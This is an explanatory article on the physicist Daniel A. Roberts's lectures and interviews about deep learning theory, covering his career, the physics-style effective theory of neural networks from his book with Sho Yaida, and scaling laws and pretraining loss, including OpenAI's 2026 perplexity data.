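# Daniel A. Roberts's talks and interviews on deep learning theory

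## Who Roberts is and where he has explained his ideas

Daniel A. Roberts is a theoretical physicist who does research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. With the physicist Sho Yaida he wrote a textbook, *The principles of deep learning theory* (2022), which uses methods from physics to work out how neural networks behave. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI), contain a great many adjustable numbers and learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Since 2019 Roberts has explained this theory, and later his work on AI models that reason, in lectures to physicists and mathematicians and in interviews for a wider public.

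Before he turned to AI, Roberts worked in physics. As an undergraduate he studied invisibility cloaks, materials that steer light around an object. He then studied at Cambridge and Oxford, took his doctorate at MIT and was a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In those years he researched black holes and quantum information. A black hole very quickly scrambles the information about anything that falls into it, but does not destroy that information. Roberts treated that scrambling as a form of chaos and asked how much computation it amounts to.

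Roberts then worked as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in New York before becoming chief technology officer of Diffeo, a startup he had co-founded in 2012. Salesforce bought Diffeo in 2019, and Roberts became a principal researcher there while keeping an affiliation with MIT. He next joined Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, where he was an AI Fellow and tried unsuccessfully to found another AI company. In 2024 he moved to OpenAI, where he contributed to its reasoning model o1 and led its Foundations of Reinforcement Learning team (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). By September 2026 he was leading Frontiers there.

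He told part of this story in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, an interview with the Sequoia partners Sonya Huang and Pat Grady. His college course in AI taught rules like "if this happens, do that", and he wrote the field off. A year or two later, as a graduate student in Britain, he came across machine learning, in which a flexible algorithm adapts to examples. That looked to him much more like physics. Huang asked whether the number of former physicists in AI was a coincidence, herd behaviour or a real fit, and he said it was all three. He argued that physicists fit the field because they work in a tight loop between theory and experiment, large neural networks allow the same loop, and physicists already know most of the mathematics.

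Before joining OpenAI, Roberts had been looking for a startup idea with the right mix of research and business. Shaun Maguire of Sequoia told him that physicists in the 1940s left whatever they were doing for the Manhattan Project, and suggested that OpenAI was now the place to be. Roberts limited the comparison to scale and ambition.

### Neurons, training and language models

Roberts's slides for *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) introduce neural networks through functions, which are rules that turn an input into an output. Some functions are easy to write down with ordinary arithmetic. The exponential function, for example, is 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, and the first few terms are enough for many purposes. In Roberts's account, AI is about functions that people compute easily but cannot describe. A child can tell whether a picture shows a cat, so a function from pictures to "cat"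 or "not cat" must exist, but nobody can write it out as a short list of sums and products.

A neural network is a recipe for building such a function out of small units, the neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and then adds one more number, its *bias*. Finally it puts the total through a simple fixed function, the activation function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the neuron computes

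z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and, in the form that University of Illinois' *Introduction, criticality in linear networks*, a set of lecture notes on the book, also uses, passes σ(z) on to the next neurons, where σ is the activation function. One common choice of σ leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights 0.5 and −1, and the bias 1. Then z = 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and the neuron passes on 0. Raise the bias to 3 and z becomes 1, so the neuron passes on 1.

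Neurons that work side by side form a *layer*, and each layer feeds the next. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's *width*, n, and the number of layers is its *depth*, L. In the simplest deep network, the multilayer perceptron, every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, so connecting two layers of width 1,000 takes a million weights, plus a thousand biases. A network with ten such steps has about ten million parameters (weights and biases together), which is tiny by current standards.

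Roberts writes the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters. At *initialization*, the computer draws θ at random from a simple probability distribution, and the resulting function is useless. *Training* then changes θ step by step until the network's outputs come close to the right ones on a set of examples. The *loss* measures how wrong the network is. In gradient descent, the usual training method, the computer works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Researchers hope the trained network will also do well on inputs that were not among the examples.

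A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is small when it gave a high probability to the token that came next. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave the right token one chance in two and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. *Pretraining* is the first and, historically, by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in huge amounts of text, so the text itself provides the right answers.

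In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries something, such as a long solution to a mathematics problem, and gets a reward if the result is good. Training then makes the choices that led to reward more likely, so the model doesn't need an answer to copy. A model can learn this way to spend time thinking before it answers. The computing power used for this thinking is called *test-time compute*.

### The talks, from 2019 to 2026

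On 20 November 2019 Roberts, then at Diffeo, gave a talk at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, titled *Deep learning as a toy model of the 1/N-expansion and renormalization*. Both terms come from physics. In a 1/N expansion, physicists solve an idealised system with infinitely many components, then add corrections in powers of 1/N, where N is the actual number of components. Renormalization is the study of how the description of a system changes as one goes from fine detail to coarse. In a neural network, the width corresponds to N, and the passage of a signal from layer to layer resembles the change from fine to coarse.

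By the summer of 2021 this had grown into a book. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) posted the draft of *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* on 18 June. It draws on research that Roberts and Yaida did with the mathematician Boris Hanin. That year Roberts and Yaida also taught the material online, in five lectures at a Princeton summer school on deep learning theory. According to *Deep Learning Theory Lectures*, a summary of the course, Roberts opened with how networks learn, Yaida gave the two lectures on the statistics of a network before training, and Roberts used the last lecture to combine the two topics and explain what follows.

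Roberts made the slides on functions for a colloquium at Brookhaven National Laboratory on 21 September 2021, which was for physicists of all kinds. From December on, he used the book's title for his talks, with nearly identical abstracts that offer a "blueprint" for analysing networks of practical relevance with tools from physics. He gave the talk at Harvard (2021) on 1 December, in a series on new technologies in mathematics, and a half-hour conference version (2021) two weeks later. In 2022 he spoke at a Lisbon seminar (2022) on mathematics, physics and machine learning on 13 January and a Fermilab theory seminar (2022) on 24 February. Later that year he gave a talk at CERN (2022) in the string theory seminar, which suggests he was trying to interest string theorists. Physics Today's *The principles of deep learning theory* (2023), a webinar held on 30 March 2023, has the same title and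 nearly the same abstract, though its notice doesn't name a speaker.

Sequoia published its interview with Roberts for its podcast Training Data on 22 October 2024 and billed him as an OpenAI researcher. But he recorded it on his second-to-last day at Sequoia, in about May, judging by his mention of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of biological molecules, as having just come out. OpenAI released o1 after the recording but before the episode came out. Roberts was therefore discussing the future of AI as a well-informed outsider, and he told his hosts that he had no idea yet what he would be working on. The conversation covers several topics, including the book, black boxes, the limits of scale, and what AI might do for mathematics and physics.

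A year later he returned as a guest. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) describes a gathering of more than 100 founders and researchers in San Francisco on 2 May 2025. Six days later the firm put Roberts's talk online as *9 Years to AGI?* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) In an introduction that also appears in a Chinese translation of the talk, *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), the host recalled that at the 2024 event Roberts had been keeping his upcoming move to OpenAI secret until another speaker announced it from the stage.

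The 2025 talk covers reinforcement learning, test-time compute, and what Roberts calls scaling science, the attempt to predict what a model will do when it is trained with far more computing power. It does not include the 1/n expansion. In June 2026 he appeared on The MAD Podcast, an interview show about AI and data, to talk about AI that makes scientific discoveries. Over seven years, he went from deriving the behaviour of networks with pen and paper to training models that might do such derivations themselves. His audiences also changed, from string theorists to investors and founders. Throughout, he has looked for the few quantities that matter in a system with an enormous number of parts.

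### Molecules and weights

In the 2024 interview, Grady asked Roberts about the distinction his essay *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* draws between looking at a system's components and looking at the system as a whole. Roberts answered with the example of the steam engine. Engineers were building steam engines about two hundred years ago, and the theory that went with them, thermodynamics, dealt only with properties that could be measured for the gas as a whole, such as pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists confirmed only later that a gas consists of moving molecules, and that its pressure and temperature come from their average behaviour.

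The classic example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is pressure, V volume, N the number of molecules, T temperature and k a constant. Roberts mentioned that one can derive it from the statistics of molecules, and the simplest textbook version takes only a few lines. It starts with N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length a. A molecule that hits a wall at speed v bounces straight back, which gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It has to cross the box and return before it hits that wall again, which takes a time of 2a/v. Its average push on the wall is 2mv divided by 2a/v, or mv²/a. Adding up the pushes of all the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, a², gives a pressure of N/V times the average of mv². Temperature measures that same average, which equals kT, so multiplying both sides by V gives the law without using the separate positions and speeds of billions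 upon billions of molecules.

The law is also slightly wrong, and Roberts joked that this is why people call it ideal. It ignores that molecules take up room and pull on one another. Physicists can derive corrections for this too, in the form PV = NkT(1 + B·N/V + …), where B depends on the forces between pairs of molecules and later terms account for groups of three or more. The first correction is usually enough for a thin gas, but the series stops being useful for a dense one.

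Roberts said on the podcast that weights and biases are the molecules of a neural network. At the level of components, a network is a few simple equations with a vast quantity of numbers in them. At the level of the system, the question is what the network did, such as whether it wrote a poem or solved a mathematics problem. For gases, physicists know how to get all the way from one level to the other, and Roberts proposed to apply the same methods literally to networks. He said the comparison "goes even further than an analogy". He had already used the history of thermodynamics in the abstract of the Brookhaven colloquium, and in his Harvard abstract he refers to a "microscopic" definition of networks and a "macroscopic" description of them.

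The comparison with a gas fits best before training, when the weights are random and their effects average out much as molecular collisions do. Even then, a network is much further from its ideal law than air is, because it has far fewer parts. Random fluctuations in an average over N independent parts shrink roughly as one over the square root of N, so they are about one part in a hundred billion for the 10²² or so molecules in a litre of air and about 3 percent for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

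The comparison fits training less well, because a gas has no equivalent process. The final weights depend on the data and the learning algorithm, which Roberts listed in his Brookhaven slides as one of the main obstacles to a theory. He also warned there that averaging over infinitely many neurons hides the subtle correlations between them, which training has to amplify for the network to learn useful features. Feature learning is itself one of the corrections in Roberts's theory, whereas corrections to the ideal gas law mostly improve its accuracy.

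## The effective theory of neural networks in his lectures

The Princeton lectures and the book set out to calculate these corrections. They aim at the function that a network computes after training. In his Brookhaven slides, Roberts expands that function around the random starting point as a Taylor series, a sum of ever higher powers:

f(x; θ*) = f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) df/dθ + ½ (θ* − θ)² d²f/dθ² + …

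Here θ is the initial set of parameters and θ* the trained one. Roberts lists three problems: the series has infinitely many terms, every term is random because θ is, and θ* depends on everything that happened during training. He addresses them with the 1/n expansion. All three problems disappear at infinite width, and the corrections then extend the theory to networks that people can build.

### Random weights and bell curves

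The book works mainly with multilayer perceptrons. If z₁ to zₙ are the sums that the n neurons of one layer compute, then neuron i of the next layer computes

zᵢ′ = bᵢ + Wᵢ₁σ(z₁) + Wᵢ₂σ(z₂) + … + Wᵢₙσ(zₙ)

Roberts and colleagues draw each initial weight independently from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance C/n, where the designer chooses C. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The biases can start at zero, and for good activation functions they should. Dividing by n keeps the signals at a steady size. Each zᵢ′ adds up n random terms, so without the division a layer ten times as wide would pass on signals with ten times the variance.

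If the signals in one layer are held fixed, each neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian too, with variance C times the average of σ(z)² over the layer below. Neurons in the first layer are exactly Gaussian because the inputs don't change. In deeper layers, the average varies with the random draw of the weights, so each neuron's distribution is a blend of narrow and broad bell curves, which has more extreme values than a single bell curve. All the neurons in a layer share the same random variance, so if one signal is unusually large, the others probably are too.

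At infinite width, the average stops fluctuating, by the law of large numbers, so the blend becomes a single bell curve and the neurons become independent. Radford Neal worked this out for networks with one hidden layer in 1996. In *Effective Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, a set of slides on the same material as the book, Yaida credits two groups with extending the idea to deep networks in 2018.

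### Criticality

In this limit a single number per layer, the variance K, gives the strength of the signal from a given input. With zero biases it passes from layer to layer by the rule

K′ = C × (the average of σ(z)² for Gaussian z with variance K)

The simplest case is a deep linear network, where σ(z) = z. Then K′ = CK, so after L layers the variance is multiplied by C^L. Over 50 layers, it grows 117-fold if C = 1.1 and shrinks to half a percent of its starting value if C = 0.9. In the first case the signal explodes, and in the second it fades until the output hardly depends on the input. Only C = 1 avoids both. Roberts and colleagues call this tuning *criticality*, after the physics of phase transitions, in which a magnet at its critical temperature sits between an ordered and a disordered state.

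Other activation functions need other values of C. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, halves the average square, so C has to be 2. With tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, C is 1, and the variance still falls, but only slowly, as one over the depth. The difference between two similar inputs must not grow or shrink exponentially either, since a network that removes the difference between two pictures can't learn to tell them apart. Some functions, including the once popular sigmoid, cannot meet these conditions for any choice of C and bias variance.

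This part of the theory is older than the book. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft recommended C = 2 for ReLU networks in 2015, and Yaida credits three papers from 2016 and 2017 with earlier work on exploding and vanishing signals. The book adds more in its treatment of finite-width networks.

### A deep linear network, worked through

A deep linear network can only compute linear functions of its input, which limits what it can learn. But its random behaviour at initialization is nontrivial, and a few lines of algebra are enough to work it out.

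Set C = 1, give every layer n neurons, and let Q be the mean squared signal in a layer, (z₁² + … + zₙ²)/n. Given Q, the neurons of the next layer are independent Gaussians with variance Q. So

Q′ = Q × (g₁² + … + gₙ²)/n

where each g is a Gaussian number with variance 1. The square of such a number has mean 1 and variance 2, so the average of n squares has mean 1 and variance 2/n. Each layer therefore multiplies Q by a random factor of mean 1 and variance 2/n, and the mean of the factor's square is 1 + 2/n. The factors in different layers are independent, so their averages multiply. After L layers,

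(mean of Q²) / (mean of Q)² = (1 + 2/n)ᴸ

A ratio of 1 would mean that every random draw of the weights gives the same signal strength. The table shows the ratio for ten layers, next to the estimate 1 + 2L/n, which includes only the first-order correction in 1/n.

| Width n | L/n | Exact ratio | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.59 | 2.00 |
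| 10 | 1 | 6.19 | 3.00 |

At width 1,000, the signal strength varies by about 14 percent from one network to another. At width 20, the variation is larger than the mean. The average signal strength is still exactly 1, but a typical network shrinks the signal to about 0.6, and a few networks with very large signals pull the average up. Tuning C perfectly doesn't reduce this variation, because criticality only fixes the average across networks, and people train one network at a time.

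### The 1/n expansion and the role of depth

At infinite width, the covariances fully describe the signals. They give the strength of the signal from each input and the similarity between the signals from two inputs. The first correction in 1/n requires one more kind of statistic, which involves four signals at a time. It measures how much the squared signals of two neurons rise and fall together because the neurons share a random variance.

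In the linear network each layer adds about 2/n to this statistic. At criticality the network also preserves what earlier layers have added, so the total after L layers is about 2L/n. For ReLU the number is 5 instead of 2, but the fluctuations still grow in proportion to L/n. Statistics that involve six signals start at (L/n)², so a theorist can drop them if L/n is small. Whether the first correction is enough therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width, not on the width alone.

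Roberts and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **L/n near zero.** The infinite-width description works. In their terms such a network isn't really deep, however many layers it has.
- **L/n small but not zero.** The neurons interact weakly and the first correction describes them well. They call these networks effectively deep.
- **L/n large.** Signals blow up in some random draws and die out in others, and the expansion is useless. So are the networks.

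The ratio in the linear example depends heavily on the order in which width and depth go to infinity. It is 1 at any depth if the width n goes to infinity first, and infinite at any width if the depth L does. If both grow with L/n fixed, the ratio tends to e to the power 2L/n, which rises from 1 toward infinity as L/n increases from 0.

Roberts and his coauthors argue that useful networks fall in the middle regime, which is also where their mathematics works best. The sizes of real models fit this claim, though it sounds a little convenient. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its ratio of depth to width, L/n, is about 0.008. GPT-3 is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the exact formulas for perceptrons don't apply to it.

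### Training with fixed features and with moving ones

All this describes a network before it has learned anything. For training, Roberts began the Princeton course with a linear model, which is linear in its parameters but not necessarily in its input:

f(x; θ) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

The functions φ are *features*, properties of the input that somebody chose in advance. Suppose the model's output is too high by ε on a training example a. A step of gradient descent changes each θⱼ by −ηεφⱼ(a), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The output on any other input x then changes by

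−ηε [φ₁(x)φ₁(a) + φ₂(x)φ₂(a) + …]

The sum in brackets is the *kernel*, k(x, a). It measures how similar x and a are in terms of the features, and so how much the model learns about x from a. A linear model is therefore a kernel method. Since the features never change, neither does the kernel, and training reduces to linear algebra. If the model starts at zero and trains only on a, whose right answer is y, it ends up predicting y × k(x, a)/k(a, a) for x.

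In his second lecture Roberts added a small quadratic term:

f(x; θ) = Σⱼ θⱼφⱼ(x) + ½ Σⱼₖ θⱼθₖψⱼₖ(x)

The quadratic term changes the slope of f with respect to θⱼ from φⱼ(x) to φⱼ(x) + Σₖ θₖψⱼₖ(x), which now serves as the feature. This feature depends on the parameters, so both it and the kernel change as the parameters do. The summary in *Deep Learning Theory Lectures* calls this a "minimal model of representation learning". It is minimal because any simpler model in this series lacks the quadratic term and so has fixed features.

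A neural network also has such a slope for each parameter. The *neural tangent kernel* is calculated by multiplying each parameter's slope at x by its slope at a, weighting the product by that parameter's learning rate, and adding up the results. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that at infinite width this kernel does not change during training.

A rough calculation shows why it stays fixed in the book's set-up, where the learning rate of each weight is also proportional to 1/n. The weights from the last hidden layer to the output are about 1/√n in size. Each hidden neuron therefore has little influence on the output, and a training step changes its signal by only about 1/√n. The output adds up n of these changes, each multiplied by a weight of about 1/√n. The changes line up with the weights, so the total is n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. The output can therefore reach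 the right answer while each hidden neuron's signal barely changes.

This solves the three problems but simplifies the network too much. Only f and its first derivative remain in the Taylor series, and the network becomes what Yaida calls a "linear model with random features". Roberts and colleagues show that one well-chosen step leads to the same trained function as many small steps of gradient descent. Real networks, however, depend on the training algorithm, and they form useful internal features, which this one cannot do.

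At finite width, the kernel changes during training. The second and third derivatives both contribute at order 1/n, so a real network at this order is cubic in its parameters, and the quadratic model simplifies this. The final answer now depends on the algorithm, as it should. The change in the kernel also grows with L/n, the ratio of depth to width, so depth increases both the ability to learn features and the random variation between networks. Roberts and colleagues expect some intermediate ratio to be best, and his last lecture covered how to estimate it.

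In this set-up, widening a network at fixed depth should weaken its representation learning, yet companies have made language models far wider and much better. Part of the explanation is that they also made the models deeper. From the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 768, to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew more than a thousandfold, while the depth-to-width ratio L/n only halved. More importantly, the set-up assumes one way of scaling weights and learning rates, and others are possible.

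### Representation learning at infinite width

Greg Yang, then at Microsoft Research, and Edward Hu made this point in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), seven months before the draft of the book appeared. They changed how the weights and learning rates depend on the width, so that the output weights start at about 1/n instead of 1/√n and the learning rates are large enough to move each hidden signal by about 1. The output still changes by n × 1/n × 1 = 1, but the hidden neurons now move however wide the network is.

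Yang and Hu classified a broad family of such scalings. At infinite width, each stable and nontrivial scaling leads to either a fixed kernel or feature learning. They tested the feature-learning limit on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The feature-learning limit performed better than the fixed-kernel limit on both, and finite networks came closer to it as they got wider.

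When Roberts tells an audience that infinite-width networks don't have representation learning, he is right about his set-up, but the statement isn't true in general. The scaling he uses prevents these networks from learning features, and making the width finite is one way to restore feature learning.

Roberts and Yaida offer a partial defence in the book's preface, where they acknowledge theorists who study other idealised limits and explain that they want to account for the finite networks practitioners use. Yaida gave a fuller reply in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (2022), where he derived a continuous family of scalings with the book's at one end and Yang's at the other. He treats the various infinite-width limits as extreme cases of one larger finite-width theory. To preserve representation learning, the depth has to grow in proportion to the width at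 the book's end, but it can stay fixed at Yang's. This seems the right way to settle the dispute, though it also means conceding that L/n isn't the controlling ratio in every set-up. A drawback of Yang's limit is that the hidden neurons interact strongly during training, so there is generally no simple closed formula for the trained network like the one the book derives.

Yang's approach has had more visible success in practice. Yang, Hu and colleagues showed in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) that with this scaling the best learning rate stays nearly the same as a model gets wider, so one can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and beat that model's published results. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining. The book similarly recommends making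 the learning rates depend explicitly on width so that settings carry over between sizes, but it contains no experiment on that scale.

The book prints no experimental confirmations. Roberts and Yaida write that they checked all their formulas by computer but left out the plots because a picture of two matching curves teaches little. Readers might still have wanted to see where the curves stop matching. Max Guillen, Philipp Misof and Jan Gerken have since supplied some of this evidence in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025). They used diagrams from particle physics to simplify the book's long calculations, and found that the first-order corrections agree with the statistics of simulated networks from a width of about 20 upwards. This is good evidence for the expansion, but it concerns random networks, not the features that a large model has after training.

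Transformers are a harder test of the book's method, which the book argues carries over to any network made of stacked layers. An appendix sketches how to treat residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Emily Dinan, Yaida and Susan Zhang carried out the analysis for transformers in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023). They calculated how signals behave before training and used the results to choose settings for real training runs.

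Some of the book's practical advice has not carried over to language models. The book ranks GELU and SWISH, two smooth relatives of ReLU, below ReLU itself because they cannot hold signals at a fully stable strength, and it recommends tanh to anyone who wants a smooth function. But GPT-3 uses GELU, and many later language models use variants of SWISH. These models also rescale their signals at every layer, which provides much of the stability that criticality provides in a plain perceptron.

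Yang's original scaling also has a gap, because it covers width but not depth. Nolan Dey and colleagues addressed this in *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of language models with many layers. They found that some scalings that look fine at large depth still leave each layer close to its linear approximation, so the model makes poor use of its depth. Their remedy extends Yang's scheme and divides each layer's contribution by the number of layers. It saved 12 to 34 percent of the computing power compared with the previous best method. The division also keeps random fluctuations at initialization from growing in proportion to depth, as they do in the book's perceptrons. Roberts and Yaida's collaborator Boris Hanin is a co-author of the paper.

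## Whether large AI systems can be understood

In a 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Sonya Huang asked Roberts whether people can ever understand AI or whether deep networks are a hopeless black box. He answered that we can understand them, and called this his contrarian position, at least among AI researchers. He said that physicists have made a lot of progress on extremely complicated systems and that neural networks fit the same framework. He hoped that AI tools would help with the work, and he expected science to catch up so that building AI would not remain an art.

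Roberts said that very large systems often become extremely simple because so much in them averages out, but he did not claim that exactly this happens in large language models. His view rests on his confidence in the methods of physics, and he had no result about ChatGPT to support it.

He gave his reasons partly in the interview and partly in a 2021 essay that shares its title with the Brookhaven slides, *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* Put together, they amount to this argument:

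1. We know every component of a neural network and every equation it follows.
2. Systems with a great many parts often obey simple laws at large scale.
3. Trained networks are systems of this kind.
4. So a predictive science of trained networks is possible.

Hardly anyone disputes that we know the components of large AI systems. In the essay, Roberts contrasts this with the human brain, where the path from physics through biology and neuroscience to psychology is probably too daunting for anyone "short of a superintelligence". But the equations alone give us little understanding of a large model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. The best way to predict its output from those numbers is to run the model, and knowing them doesn't explain why it gave that output. So the argument depends on whether large systems obey simple laws, and whether trained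 networks are among the systems that do.

### The principle of sparsity

Roberts begins his case for simple laws with the problem of sorting pictures into two classes. Nine black or white pixels can make 2⁹ = 512 pictures, and there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort them. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every way of sorting were equally likely, no learning method could use a few labelled pictures to sort the rest better than by guessing, a result known as the "no free lunch" theorem. Since people and machines do learn, the problems they solve must have structure.

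Physics has the same problem. If a theory has N parts and every group of them can interact with its own strength, physicists have to measure about 2ᴺ numbers. By the time they had measured them all, they would have done nearly every possible experiment, and the theory would be a look-up table. Roberts's *principle of sparsity* is that a theory should have far fewer parameters than experiments it describes.

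He gets there with three restrictions. Only a few parts can interact at a time, they must be neighbours, and the interaction strength must be the same everywhere. For example, 20 tiny magnets in a ring, each pointing up or down, have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible arrangements, and the theory has to give the energy of each one.

| What can interact | Numbers needed for N parts | For 20 magnets |
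|---|---|---|
| Any group | about 2ᴺ | 1,048,555 |
| Only pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 |
| Only neighbours | N | 20 |
| Only neighbours, all equally strongly | 1 | 1 |

With the last theory, one measurement is enough to calculate the energies of all the arrangements, up to a constant. Roberts's real-world example is the electric charge, which sets an interaction strength of about 1/137. With that number, physicists can predict the result of more or less any experiment on light and matter. He speculates that the universe may be like this because, without sparsity, there might be no local observers to do experiments.

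Roberts then applies the same counting to networks. Given D training examples, a general description of how the network's outputs on them vary together takes about 2ᴰ numbers. At infinite width it takes about D², because pairs are enough, and the first 1/n correction raises this to about D⁴. He calls even the corrected theory "quite sparse". That seems generous, since a million examples already give more pairs than GPT-3 has parameters. In his defence, the theory lets people calculate these numbers from the inputs and a few settings, so nobody has to measure them.

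For a large trained model, Roberts has only an indirect argument. The model works, so by the no-free-lunch theorem there must be structure. That is a good reason to think the model has a shorter description than a look-up table, but that description could still be billions of numbers long. It may take that many to describe a model that encodes a large part of what people have written down.

### Molecules and trained weights

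If two molecules of nitrogen in a room change places, nothing about the room changes. Trained weights are different. Suppose someone shuffles the weights within each layer of a trained language model. Their average, their variance and the whole distribution of their values stay the same, but the model now produces nonsense. So no statistic of this kind can do for a trained network what temperature does for a gas. (One can swap whole neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, but that is a much smaller freedom.)

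Roberts accepts part of this objection, writing in the essay that the parameters are not the right variables for understanding the computation. He proposes correlations between neurons instead. But the correlations he calculates describe a population of networks with different random starting weights, whereas users and regulators care about one particular model.

However, shuffling the weights does not rule out a simple law for some other property of a trained model. The best candidate so far is the model's loss.

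### Scaling laws and a model that explains them

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss of language models falls as a power law as the models get larger. Each tenfold increase in parameters cut the loss by about 16 percent, provided there was enough data. Similar laws held for the amount of data and computing power. The ratio of depth to width, which matters so much in Roberts's theory, made little difference over a wide range.

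In 2024, Roberts suggested that scaling laws may come from the data, and from having a lot of it, as long as the architecture "isn't sick in some way". He had already worked on a mathematical version of this idea with Alexander Maloney and James Sully in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022).

Their model starts from the *spectrum* of a dataset, which lists the variance of the examples along the direction in which they vary most, then along the next most important direction, and so on. In natural data, these variances often fall as a power law, with the i-th proportional to 1/i¹⁺ᵅ for some positive α. Maloney, Roberts and Sully generate artificial data with such a spectrum, pass it through random features, and fit a linear model to the result.

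A simplified calculation shows where the scaling law comes from. Suppose a model with P parameters learns the P strongest directions perfectly and misses the others. Its loss is the total variance of the directions it missed:

1/(P+1)¹⁺ᵅ + 1/(P+2)¹⁺ᵅ + … ≈ 1/(αPᵅ)

The power law in the data has become a power law in the loss. If α = 1, the loss is about 0.095 for 10 parameters and 0.00995 for 100, so ten times as many parameters cut it to roughly a tenth. The full calculation also includes the number of training examples. Whichever is in short supply, parameters or examples, limits how far the loss can fall, so it is best to increase both in proportion. A group at DeepMind reached the same conclusion in 2022 from experiments on language models.

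The power law cannot go on forever. A 28 × 28 pixel image has only 784 directions, and a linear model that works on the raw pixels soon runs out of them. Nonlinear features, like those in a neural network, extend the spectrum by combining pixels. Once the extended spectrum runs out too, the loss plateaus, and more parameters or data no longer help.

This neatly explains why there should be a power law, but finding the exponent for language models requires first measuring the relevant spectrum of language. The model's features are also fixed, so it lacks the representation learning that Roberts considers essential to deep networks. That could be a weakness of the model, or evidence that scaling laws don't depend on representation learning.

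### Predicting GPT-4

The most impressive use of a scaling law is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, which Roberts showed in his 2025 talk as a model for a science of scaling. As OpenAI described in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), researchers trained a series of smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve of the form

loss = aCᵇ + c

where C is the computing power used for training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The researchers made the prediction shortly after the big run started, without using its partial results, and it was highly accurate.

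OpenAI also predicted fairly accurately how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But on another task in the report, which involved judging past decisions, models had been getting worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong answer for this task, even though it gave the right one for the loss.

### The loss data of 2026

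OpenAI's chief scientist returned to this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). He describes pretraining as a simple but "less interpretable" process whose results other methods then harness. He proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, and he published OpenAI's figures. Unlike Roberts, he makes no claim here about understanding what goes on inside the models, though perplexity can still track their progress.

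The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the right next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year, in relative terms, and now rises by about 17 percent.

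A single scaling law would predict the opposite. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above c shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the curve should flatten. But each scaling law applies to a particular way of training, and a better method starts a new curve, whereas the constant in the gas law stays the same when someone builds a better steam engine. The discrepancy therefore doesn't refute scaling laws, but it does limit what they can forecast.

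The break has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum comment, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of research at once and quickly built bigger models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens, and the test set was small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that this explains the break.

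Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used for training. OpenAI's chart shows them by date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

### From loss to capabilities

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model can do. Roberts conceded in 2024 that it is hard to translate loss into capabilities, and wondered what it would feel like to talk to the next generation of models. He hoped to judge the speed of progress from the steps between generations.

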